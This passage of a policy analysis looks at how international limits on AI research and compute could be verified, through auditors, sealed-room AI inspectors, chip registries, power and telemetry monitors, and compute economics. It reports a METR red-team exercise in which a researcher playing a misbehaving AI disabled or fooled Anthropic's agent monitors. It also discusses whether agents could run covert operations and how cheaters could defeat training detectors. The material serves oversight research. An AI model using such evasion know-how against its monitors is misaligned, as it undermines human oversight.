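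The formula assumes that inspectors recognise every violation they look at. If they recognise disguised research only half the time, 300 clean checks rule out a share above 2% instead of 1%. Even a small share can be a lot of work, since 1% of 5 million requests a day is 50,000, and 0.03% is 1,500. Random checks are therefore better at detecting a large illegal training run, which would fill many records, than a few researchers who secretly use Model B.

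Imperfect checks may still deter cheating. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, assumes that states will try to prove their compliance while looking for ways around the checks, and will cheat only if they expect to stay hidden. A cheating state has to avoid detection every day, so if inspectors have a 10% chance of catching it on any given day, it has about a 4% chance of going undetected for a month.

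Deterrence weakens if a state caught cheating can blame a technical fault. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, ten thousand checks of an honest laboratory would produce about ten apparent violations. Cankaya warns that an agreement would collapse if governments treated every fault as cheating. He wants them to agree in advance on how an investigation would proceed and how much more the accused state must disclose at each step.

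The Oxford report also leaves out agreements that are purely about beliefs or intentions, because inspectors would have nothing to observe. A rule against using AI "to advance AI research" is close to a rule about intentions. Negotiators would do better to restrict actions that leave evidence, for example by specifying which models may connect to the machines that run experiments.

### What companies have let outsiders see

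METR's Frontier Risk Report, from May 2026, is the nearest thing to a trial of such inspections. METR says that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to some private information, including how staff used the models. METR wanted to know whether AI agents could run inside a company without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they could plausibly start a small operation this way, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation.

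One METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI and trying to get past the software that monitors the company's AI agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR found this reassuring about current models, which need written reasoning for hard tasks. The result is less reassuring for a treaty, because employees trying to break one can plan in their heads.

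Cotra described the limits of this access on the blog Planned Obsolescence in July. METR had to prepare its questions in advance, and each had to connect obviously to the risk of AI acting against its developers' wishes. It could not simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact them. For months only a small group inside METR could discuss all the evidence, and new considerations came up as soon as more people saw it. A friend of Cotra's compared the process to checking a building's security by asking the owners about unlocked doors instead of looking at the blueprints.

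METR's access to Anthropic's systems improved in the autumn. Its researchers could use internal systems much as employees do, according to *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026). For the assessment that followed, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know what kind of evidence is missing but not what it shows.

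Inspectors who hold secrets are also targets for theft. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models in March and probed its systems in May, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. An international inspectorate with access to every leading laboratory would be a far more attractive target.

### Checking without taking the secrets

An inspector who sees enough to recognise a new training method has also learned the method. Unlike a missile, a useful algorithm may fit in a few sentences, so an inspector could memorise it and take it away. Several proposals would therefore have a machine examine the secret material and report only the result to people.

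*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) describes an AI auditor that reads private files and can answer questions about them only with True, False, Unsure or Error. Each answer carries at most two bits, so a thousand answers reveal no more than 250 bytes, far too little to steal a model. They could still reveal an algorithm, because twenty True-or-False answers are enough to single out one possibility in a million, so the two sides would have to agree on the questions. In the prototype, the inspected party can choose and supply access to the outside model that reads the files, such as Gemini or GPT, which a rival government would be unlikely to accept.

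Cankaya would put the AI inspectors in a sealed room inside the data centre. The room would hold at least three sets of computers, one trusted by each side and one by a third party. When inspectors challenge a record, the company brings in the matching data. Each set repeats the calculation, checks that the declared model produced the declared output, and judges whether the use was legal. A verdict leaves the room only if all the sets agree, and a verdict that the record is clean contains no other information.

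Cankaya also describes a way to prove that a computer no longer holds the data it processed. Inspectors fill its memory with random data and ask for pieces of it at unpredictable moments. A computer that had kept anything else would not have room for all the random data. For a group of servers, this takes tens of minutes for working memory and hours for disks. Both sides could use this method in the sealed room to wipe the AI inspectors after each audit.

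The system is a working draft, and many of its parts have not been built. It also suits inference better than training, because repeating part of a training run could occupy an entire data centre.

Cryptography might eventually replace the sealed room. An article in Lawfare explains that one country can run agreed code on its private data and prove to another that the result is correct, without showing the data. Producing such proofs is still slow. One system that Cankaya cites needed 803 seconds on a single chip to prove that a fairly small model had processed 2,048 tokens, so 300 such checks would take almost three days. The proof would also show only that the agreed inspector examined the right record, and the inspector could still mistake AI research for ordinary programming.

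The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040 transparency plan* would make inspection easier by confining all training and experiments to special research data centres, where American and Chinese auditors would make sure that companies logged everything. Agents that help with AI research would have to run there too. Ordinary data centres could run only approved models and could not train new ones. An agent in an ordinary data centre could still suggest an idea or write some code for a researcher to take to a research centre, but it could not run experiments itself.

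The plan's more secretive versions would put the researchers behind the same security boundary as the chips. Auditors inside would see everything, and the public would get redacted reports. Researchers who went home could still reveal algorithms they remembered, so the strictest version would not let them leave or communicate with anyone outside. The AI Futures Project guesses that 47% of algorithmic progress would leak if researchers could come and go, and 14% if they could not. It calls these guesses very rough and says its members are not security experts.

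### Publishing all AI research

The group's preferred version would make almost everything from the research data centres public, including algorithms, code, experiments and AI reasoning. Model parameters and some training data would stay secret, protected partly by a limit of about one megabyte a second on all data leaving the centres. At that rate, copying a one-terabyte model would take more than eleven days, and anyone could inspect the traffic. Outsiders could also buy time on the chips and run experiments on the same terms as the companies' researchers.

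Cotra, on Planned Obsolescence, argues that this would make compliance almost trivial to check, because people could look for themselves. Competitors have the expertise and the motive to find violations. Rules could be less detailed, since outsiders could object to anything that broke their spirit. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* adds that a cheater can study the habits of a small team of auditors, but can't predict every analysis that thousands of strangers will run. These arguments are strong for a use restriction in particular, because the published record would include what the agents did.

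The main drawback is that secret projects could read the record too. The group guesses that 67% of algorithmic progress would reach them. It accepts this because it fears bad regulation more than secret projects, and thinks regulators would make fewer mistakes if outside experts could see the evidence. Someone who expects large hidden data centres should probably oppose full publication. Scher lists keeping algorithms and data secret among the measures that would delay covert projects, and full publication would rule that measure out.

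Companies might also avoid safety experiments that could embarrass them if they couldn't keep the results private. They would have to give up some of their most valuable property, and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. For this reason, Cotra expects governments to settle for outside auditors, and hopes more of them will work inside companies.

Even with publication, governments would still have to decide what to forbid. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* welcomes wide public knowledge of how companies train their models, though it is unsure about the group's version. It objects that the plan explains in detail how governments would see each other's compute but has no procedure for deciding what to do next. If the published logs showed agents at one laboratory making a dangerous discovery, Washington and Beijing could still disagree over whether the work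 had to stop.

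## How would limits on compute work, and how could they be checked?

Inspectors would need to do much less reading and interviewing to check a limit on compute than a limit on AI use, because they could start by counting chips. AI development needs chips, data and algorithms. Anyone can copy data and algorithms onto a disk, but chips are physical goods, which is why *Verification for International AI Governance* describes them as easier to control than the other two. Chips should also stay important no matter how AI methods change, because chips designed for AI far outperform other hardware.

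Few companies make AI chips. IFP names TSMC and Samsung among the leading foundries, which manufacture chips that other companies design. Even China's limited production has relied on American and allied equipment. The chips also need a lot of electricity. IFP cites a projection that a single training run could draw 4 to 14 gigawatts by 2030, while a large nuclear reactor supplies about one.

### Totals, research limits and shares

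If a compute cap allows the imagined laboratory 50,000 H100-equivalents, inspectors need to know how many chips it has and how fast they are, but not what they are used for. The cap also limits how large a training run the laboratory can complete in a given time. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 FLOP a second, so a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take 50,000 of them at least 23 days. In practice it would take a good deal longer, because chips spend much of a training run waiting for data.

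A limit on research compute would let a laboratory own any number of chips but use no more than, say, 20,000 for AI research. An allocation rule would instead limit research to a share of the laboratory's chips, such as 20%. The two rules have the same effect on a laboratory with 100,000 chips. If it buys another 100,000, the fixed limit stays at 20,000 while the share grows to 40,000. Under either rule, inspectors have to sort the work on each group of chips into broad categories, but they don't have to read the work itself. Both rules therefore fall between a pure compute cap and a use restriction.

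### The 70/25 proposal

The AI Futures Project has worked out an allocation rule that would require frontier companies to devote at least 70% of their compute to inference for outside customers and at least 25% to safety research that they publish. They could use the remaining 5% for capability work, including training, experiments and the agents that help with either. The imagined laboratory would have 5,000 of its 100,000 H100-equivalents left for making better models. That would be a drastic change because, as IFP points out, the leading companies now use more compute to develop models than to serve the public.

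The customer share lets companies keep earning money, and the safety share supports research that can need a lot of compute. A company could also donate its safety compute to outside nonprofits. Publication should discourage companies from passing off capability work as safety research, but the group doesn't fully rely on this. It would start the safety share at about 5%, an amount it could accept going entirely to capability work, and raise it to 25% once the publication rules had been shown to work. Even then, its estimates assume that the safety research would improve capabilities as much as another 5% of capability compute, bringing the effective allowance for capability work to 10%. All these percentages are examples, and the group wants governments to test the companies' unreleased models and adjust the shares based on the results.

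A temporary pause would raise the customer share to 100%. The laboratory could go on selling Model B but couldn't train a successor, and any chips its customers didn't need would have to stand idle. The AI Futures Project sees this as a stopgap that a government could impose with little preparation. Companies might still build up training data for later use, and their staff could keep making inference more efficient. Safety experiments would stop too unless the rule exempted them, and then regulators would again have to tell safety research from capability research.

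Work for customers can also be used for research. The laboratory might have an outside company run Model B on a million programming problems, which would count towards the 70% because the outside company is a customer. That company would grade the answers, throw away the bad ones and sell the rest back as training data for Model C. To prevent this, the AI Futures Project would ban companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on customer data, including any logs they keep from serving customers.

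Both bans concern where training data comes from, which nobody can tell from a count of chips. The group would rely on auditors with about as much access as a privileged employee. These auditors would also confirm that inference described as being for outsiders really was. The group thinks that protecting and interviewing whistleblowers might be enough within one country if the penalties were harsh, but it expects more difficulty between countries. If the United States and China agreed to a pause without preparing for one, each might have to shut down most of its AI chips for a time.

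### Finding and counting the chips

Counting chips needs less new technology than any other check. IFP wants the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export control agency, to build a registry from chipmakers' sales information. Inspectors could compare the registry with the foundries' production records and with the chips they find in data centres, then ask owners to explain any that are missing. Chips that were never recorded would escape this check. A registry of owners also wouldn't show who uses the chips. According to IFP, the White House has asserted that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI used cloud services to train its model Kimi K3 on Nvidia chips in Thailand.

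Satellites can photograph data centres and sense their heat without anyone's permission. IFP wants intelligence agencies to use them to find large groups of foreign chips. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement to stronger checks. That seems right, because a picture of a building can't show how many chips are inside or whether they are training a model.

### Telling training from inference

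Checking an allocation rule requires evidence of what the chips are used for. Most experiments so far have tested ways to distinguish training from inference, which would be enough if companies trained models only for themselves and ran them only for customers.

Training and inference leave different physical traces. In inference, the chips only calculate the model's answer. In training, they also work backwards through the calculation to find how each parameter should change, and then update the parameters. The backward step takes about twice as much arithmetic as calculating the answer.

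Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, looked for these traces in nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of chip and built a classifier. Over five rounds, they invented new disguises for training and taught the classifier to recognise them. But the readings pass through software that the chip's owner controls, so the owner can falsify them unless tamper-resistant hardware protects them.

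In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided this problem by clamping a probe around the power cable of a single chip. Inspectors could own such a probe themselves. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used the same kind of probe but recorded only permitted work and flagged anything that looked different, so inspectors don't have to anticipate how someone might cheat.

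One power meter might even be enough for a whole data centre. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the building's power draw rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program that follows this rhythm even when it drifts.

| Check | Tested on | Undisguised training | Disguised training |
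|---|---|---|---|
| Chip's own readings (Rahman and Tajdari) | Nine types of chip | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% detected with the hardest disguises |
| Probe on the power cable (Gargiulo and Kulp) | One chip | 97% accuracy | At least 99% detected with three disguises; 48–88% with a fourth, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Probe compared with permitted work (Kimpson) | One chip | At least 99.9% detected | At least 99.9% detected |
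| Meter for the whole site (Kimpson and colleagues) | Simulated data centre | At least 96% detected within five minutes | At least 87% detected within a day |

Inspectors probably couldn't match these results in a working data centre, because false alarms increase with the number of chips. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 70,000 chips serving customers would raise about 8,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms, since a large training run should trigger alarms on thousands of chips at once, but they would then miss small experiments.

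Kimpson also found that a dishonest owner could defeat the monitor by training a model while inspectors recorded the permitted work. Adding 18 five-second stretches of training to 340 stretches of permitted work raised the alarm threshold so far that the monitor missed one disguised run completely and gave no sign that anything was wrong.

However, the disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried cut training speed by 28–69%. The best one varied the amount of work in each cycle and hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations in the simulated data centre. In small training tests, though, it took 93–267% more compute to reach the same result. Even if the meter never caught it, a company using this disguise would get only about a quarter to a half of the training its chips could otherwise do. The meter detects a rhythm, so it also flags other work with a similar cycle.

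### Checking what a laboratory declares

Inspectors can also test whether a laboratory's account of its work is true. Cankaya's proposal for random checks depends on a device that records hashes of network traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for such a device, which would be placed on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. Splitters divide the light in the optical fibres so that each side can watch the other's equipment, and neither has to trust a shared processor. The device also rewrites spare fields in the network packets and evens out their timing, because a laboratory could hide messages in either.

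Taps at the boundary make it hard to get Model C out of the building unnoticed, but they can't stop the laboratory from training it inside. Taps between the servers could detect the training. Nobody has built the boundary device, though Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could make a demonstration version in a few months. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists unanswered questions about taps between servers, including whether the light would need amplifying after the tap splits it.

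When trusted computers re-run a declared calculation, as in Cankaya's sealed room, small mismatches are normal because chips round numbers slightly differently. A laboratory could try to hide extra work within the margin inspectors allow for these mismatches.

If the records pass, inspectors can add up the confirmed work and compare it with what the chips could have done. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) rates the feasibility of this compute accounting as medium and puts its development time at under a year. The comparison is difficult partly because chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a laboratory might declare a training run of 10^25 FLOP when its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25.

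A power meter seems an obvious way to check the total, since every operation uses energy. But the energy per operation depends on things the owner controls, such as the chip's voltage and the number format it uses. Inspectors have to accept any total that honest work could explain. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, derive how much hidden work this allows, provided the chips have time for it:

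hidden operations ≤ [(r_high − r_low) × declared operations + overhead] / r_hidden

Here r_high and r_low are the most and the least energy that a declared operation might use, and r_hidden is the least that a hidden one might use. The overhead is the uncertainty about energy spent on other things, such as cooling. Suppose the overhead is zero and a declared operation uses between 1 and 1.5 units of energy. Inspectors must allow 150 units for 100 declared operations, but the laboratory can do them with 100. If hidden operations use half a unit each, the laboratory can run 100 of them with the remaining 50 units.

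In the worst case on Nvidia A100 chips, a power meter alone could miss hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format. Re-running the declared work, along with other restrictions, reduced the figure to 5.9%. If that held for the imagined laboratory, the laboratory could hide work worth 5,900 H100-equivalents, more than the 5,000 that the 70/25 proposal leaves for capability work. So even the best version of this check would be too coarse to enforce a 5% share on its own.

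### Building the limit into the hardware

In attestation, a secret key inside a chip signs a statement of what software the chip is running, and inspectors can check the signature remotely. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also describes meters on the chip that would track clock cycles, and protected areas that could check a workload without exposing the model or its data.

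Baker and colleagues think that inspectors could learn more from on-chip security features than from any other method, but that these features pose severe security challenges and that governments might have to replace older chips. Some chips already have features of this kind. A government would also have to trust whoever designed and made its rival's chips. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey that found that no single check on design or manufacture was good enough against a highly capable attacker.

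An inference-only refit would slow the connections between groups of chips to a speed that is enough for inference but makes large training runs impractical. Inspectors would then have less need to look for such runs. The refit relies on the fact that chips training a model together must constantly exchange updates to it, whereas copies of a model serving different customers don't need to exchange data.

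Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested limiting the data rate between two servers with two chips each. Training sent about 1 gigabyte a second between the servers, and inference about 10 kilobytes, or 100,000 times less. A limit of 1 megabyte a second was high enough for generating text, images and video, though images came close to the limit. Training a model with 671 billion parameters requires exchanging about 1.3 terabytes at each step. At the limit, one exchange would take 15 days, whereas a whole step normally takes around 10 seconds.

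The limit also remained effective against DiLoCo, a training method that cut traffic about a hundredfold by having servers work separately and rarely exchange results. Better methods of this kind could weaken the refit. Loading a model onto the chips also exceeds the limit, so a real system would need an exception for that. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes restricting memory and storage as well, with each group of machines just large enough to serve a model of a fixed maximum size. The AI Futures Project's international plan relies on inference-only refits, and Cankaya wants a demonstration of one before other pilots.

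### Research that looks like service

Even a perfect test for training would miss much of automated AI research. Model B's agents use inference to propose experiments, write code and interpret results. Customers' agents also run on inference, and power measurements can't distinguish the two. A refitted data centre could therefore host thousands of automated researchers, as long as their large training experiments ran elsewhere.

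Reinforcement learning makes training even harder to distinguish from inference, because the model generates its attempts at a task through inference, which can take up most of the compute. Partly for this reason, Clymer judged in *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* that early prototypes of these checks would probably be ineffective, but later became more hopeful about stronger versions.

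Under the 70/25 proposal, inspectors mainly need to know who asked for the inference. Bills and network traffic would help, because real customers pay and their answers are sent outside the data center. But neither would show whether a customer was secretly working for the laboratory. To find that out, inspectors would need auditors inside the company or access to the prompts. A pure compute cap avoids this problem, but only by reducing the chips available for both research and serving customers.

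### How ready the checks are

*Verification for International AI Governance* rates rules on what data centres compute as impossible to verify today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. This rating uses deliberately pessimistic assumptions, such as that developers can train large models across many small sites, that algorithms improve quickly, and that armies and spies use AI for secret work. One workable scheme would need special verification hardware in data centres, plus a separate data centre that both sides had checked and could use for confidential tests. The report rates agreements to pool AI resources as already verifiable, and detailed rules on AI weapons as hard to verify even after five years. Governments could probably check a cap on the number of chips sooner than rules on data-centre computation, because a cap doesn't depend on what the chips compute.

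According to IFP, technical AI verification is a very young field, with barely 50 people working on it worldwide and few working prototypes. Equipment is one obstacle, since a single rack of the newest AI hardware can cost more than $3 million. IFP wants the US government to help set up shared test hardware and a complete verifiable data centre. It also proposes a contest in which teams win prizes for breaking mock agreements undetected or for catching teams that break them. IFP warns that without progress on verification, "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing, because governments that wanted a reliable agreement today would probably need large-scale inspections or data-centre shutdowns.

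Even with better devices, governments would have to trust one another's declarations, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors and whoever settles disputes. Friedman makes this point in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* about the AI Futures Project's plan, which requires declarations and refits covering about 99% of the world's AI compute. Friedman is right, but imperfect checks can still deter cheating.

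Timing may be the bigger problem. OpenAI's leaders think AI could be doing a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028, well before five years of work on verification would be finished. An agreement made by then would probably have to start with chip counts, resident auditors and perhaps some shutdowns, then add finer limits on research compute as checks on those limits became reliable.

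## How much would each limit slow automated AI research?

Once agents do most of the work, the imagined laboratory might have the equivalent of 50,000 researchers instead of 500, but the same number of chips. People who study AI progress disagree about how much this would speed up research. Some expect a very large speedup, because so many capable researchers would choose better experiments and waste less compute. Others expect most of the new researchers to be waiting for chips, because testing each idea requires training a model. A limit on chips would therefore do little if the researchers can manage with fewer, but if a shortage of chips already holds them back, having fewer AI researchers would make little difference.

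### Researchers and chips in one formula

Economists describe the problem with a production function, which gives the output for any combination of inputs:

Y = [aK^ρ + (1−a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the rate of algorithmic progress, K is the compute for research experiments, L is research labour, whether done by people or AI systems, and a, between 0 and 1, is the weight of compute relative to labour. The parameter ρ determines how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually convert it into the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ), which is roughly the percentage by which a company changes its ratio of compute to labour when their relative price changes by 1%. Compute and labour are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case more of one is of limited use without more of the other.

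Let a = 0.5 and start with K = L = 1, which makes Y = 1. If σ = 0.5, then ρ = −1 and the formula simplifies to Y = 2KL/(K + L). Y can't exceed 2K however large L becomes, so an unlimited supply of researchers would only double the rate of progress, and halving the compute would cancel the whole gain.

If σ = 2, then ρ = 0.5 and Y = (0.5√K + 0.5√L)². A hundredfold rise in labour then makes progress about 30 times as fast, and halving the compute barely slows it.

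| Compute for experiments (K) | Research labour (L) | Rate of progress if σ = 0.5 | Rate of progress if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 100 | 1.98 | 30.3 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 1.00 | 28.7 |
| 1 | 50 | 1.96 | 16.3 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 0.99 | 15.1 |

With σ = 0.5, governments should limit the compute for experiments, because halving the AI labour would slow research by only 1% and banning it completely would at most halve the rate of progress. With σ = 2, they should limit the AI labour, because halving it would nearly halve the rate and banning it completely would reduce the rate from 30 to 1.

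However, AI researchers also run on chips, so a cap on all of a laboratory's compute would leave fewer chips for both agents and experiments. Halving the chips for both would halve the rate of progress whatever the value of σ, as the last row of the table shows. The dispute over σ therefore matters most for rules that restrict only experiments or only agents. A laboratory under a total cap could recover some of the loss by moving chips to whichever use helped more, and could run more agents on the same chips as its algorithms improved.

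### What the companies' spending shows

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. It uses 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries over this period, and the companies responded by greatly increasing their compute per employee. The resulting estimate is σ = 2.58, which would make compute and labour strong substitutes.

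They then replaced research compute in the model with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Each of these experiments became more expensive relative to salaries, even though each unit of compute became cheaper, because models grew so quickly. This version gave an estimate of σ = −0.10. An elasticity can't be negative under the formula, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers would add nothing without more large experiments.

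The high estimate falls to 1.49 if the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 if chip prices are calculated differently, which would make compute and labour complements. The low estimate changes less with such choices but has a more basic weakness. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for most companies' research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, a ratio taken from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, and they acknowledge that the estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result. Their headcounts also include staff who are not researchers. The data are probably too poor to rule out either of the worked cases.

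### The case that labour can get round the bottleneck

Davidson argues in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that compute will hold AI researchers back less than economists' figures suggest. Using the same formula with a = 0.5, he calculates that with unlimited labour and fixed compute, progress can reach at most 2^(−1/ρ) times its starting rate when ρ is negative. A study of American manufacturing found ρ to be about −0.4, which gives a maximum of about 6 times the starting rate. Estimates from across the economy give maximums from about 2 to 100 times.

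Davidson doubts that these estimates apply to AI research. They come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, while automation could change it by a factor of thousands. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. In a survey he cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. Factories that gain workers also do better once they have had time to reorganise, and fast-thinking AI systems might need only days or weeks to do so.

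Davidson also argues that if algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of ability. A sceptic can answer that only experiments close to the size of the largest models matter, and that greater efficiency doesn't increase the number of those. Davidson replies that this number has fallen considerably over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down. This is a good argument against σ being close to zero, but a weaker one against compute caps, because the experiments kept getting bigger throughout those years and a cap would stop that growth.

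He also points out that AI can be improved in several ways, including better scaffolding and experiments that researchers stop early, and that only one of them has to avoid the bottleneck. Finally, he finds a ceiling below 10 implausible given everything that abundant labour could do. He bases that last argument mostly on his judgement and conversations with AI researchers.

Davidson concludes that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, which puts σ between 0.83 and 1. Cotra's simple model, in which labour has to quadruple to double the rate of progress, is at the top of this range. Across the range, a hundredfold rise in labour would make progress 6 to 10 times as fast. After that rise, halving the compute for experiments would slow research by 29–40%, and halving the labour would slow it by 19–29%. So even people who accept Davidson's arguments should expect a limit on compute to have a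 large effect. But it might not prevent very fast progress. Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that, within a year and without new hardware, better software could improve AI as much as a 100,000-fold increase in training compute would.

### How much compute past discoveries needed

Another approach is to ask which past innovations a cap would have prevented. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek's V3, both leading open models when they came out, and uses the original papers to estimate the compute and hardware behind each one. Researchers limited to eight H100s could still have made about half of the innovations. So could researchers limited to the total compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019.

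Eight H100s are a tiny fraction of the imagined laboratory's 100,000, and few enough to hide easily. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But his figures leave out a lot of compute. Papers seldom report failed experiments, and many innovations needed later tests at larger scale before anyone could rely on them. The list also excludes reinforcement learning and whatever the leading companies keep secret. On the other hand, researchers under a cap would adapt by running smaller experiments or running their chips for longer.

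The compute used for each innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, and the hardware about 2.1-fold. If these trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will need around 1,000 H100s. A cap at that level would probably slow discovery, and it would leave the laboratory with only 1% of its present chips.

Barnett counts every innovation equally, whether it saved a little compute or a great deal. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured the savings by training small language models with and without well-known improvements. They found that the improvements together reduced the compute needed for a given result by a factor of less than ten. Other researchers had estimated the total reduction between 2012 and 2023 at a factor of about 22,000.

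Most of the difference seems to come from improvements that save more compute as training runs get larger. Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design at several sizes. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy target and about a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. Extending this trend to training runs typical of 2023, they estimated that the Transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and training data added a factor of 3.7, and the remaining changes a factor of 2.6, for a combined gain of about 3,360 times. The Transformer and the better balance, the two improvements that depend on scale, make up 88% of this gain, measured in logarithms because the gains multiply.

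Both studies discuss the Transformer, and its history shows why they reach such different conclusions about caps. Its inventors used eight older Nvidia chips with a combined capacity less than a tenth that of one H100, so Barnett's strictest cap would not have stopped them. But a cap on the size of training runs would have prevented most of the benefit. Gundlach and colleagues add that an idea that works well only at large scale can look unimpressive in a small experiment, so researchers without much compute may never notice how good it is.

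This makes compute caps look more effective than Barnett's count suggests, but it relies on a long extrapolation. The largest Transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and a modest error in the measured LSTM trend would change the total a lot. The experiments also didn't vary the training data. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) did, for the years 2019 to 2025, with runs of up to 10^19 FLOP. At that scale, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient.

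Other evidence also suggests that methods can improve a lot without larger training runs. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. But such estimates are very uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions can change them by almost a factor of ten.

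Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* applies the Transformer result to policy, using an earlier version of the figures. If training runs had stayed at 10^18 FLOP from 2017 to 2025, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7, and nearly all of that slower progress would have come from the Transformer. A fixed limit on training compute should therefore stay effective for longer than one would expect from past efficiency gains.

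Holding algorithms back would be much harder while compute kept growing, because larger training runs make the best ideas more obvious. On today's chips, even a badly built Transformer would easily beat a good LSTM. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* plan would try to slow algorithmic progress while training runs grow from 10^26 FLOP to 10^32 by 2035. A limit on using AI for AI research would face the same problem if compute were not limited too. Human researchers would have less help from AI, but discoveries would become easier to make as compute grew.

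### The acceleration of 2026

Those studies mostly cover the years before AI agents did much research, but data OpenAI published in November 2026 extend into the period when they did. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the pretraining loss of the company's models on code from OpenAI's own codebase. This loss, given as log-perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before, so lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and newer models have scored below 0.8, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki thinks a similar surge of advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

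In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 of the models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

A lower loss can come from better methods, a larger training run or both, so the curve can't show how much of the change was due to software, or who found the better methods. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers an explanation that doesn't involve AI systems doing research. In this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem, applied two years of ordinary human research all at once, and used chips it had been unable to exploit before. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but thinks another explanation should be accepted only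 if it is more convincing.

The earlier part of the curve fits this account. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Because the old slope was so close to zero, any recovery would look dramatic when measured as a ratio of the new slope to the old. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI tested the models on only a small amount of text, and that a change in how its models split text into tokens may have affected the scores.

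If gw is right, a compute cap could have prevented a good part of the acceleration, while a ban on AI assistance might have prevented very little. Evidence from Anthropic suggests the opposite: METR tentatively attributed most of the acceleration there to AI assistance, not to faster growth in compute. But Lorica reports that other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. Lorica also reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

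Compute could still have been important at Anthropic despite METR's result. The company's compute kept growing, though no faster than before, and a cap would have ended that growth. A doubling of the pace is also compatible with either of the worked cases. If the pace reached five or ten times the old one without faster growth in compute, a σ as low as 0.5 would become very hard to defend.

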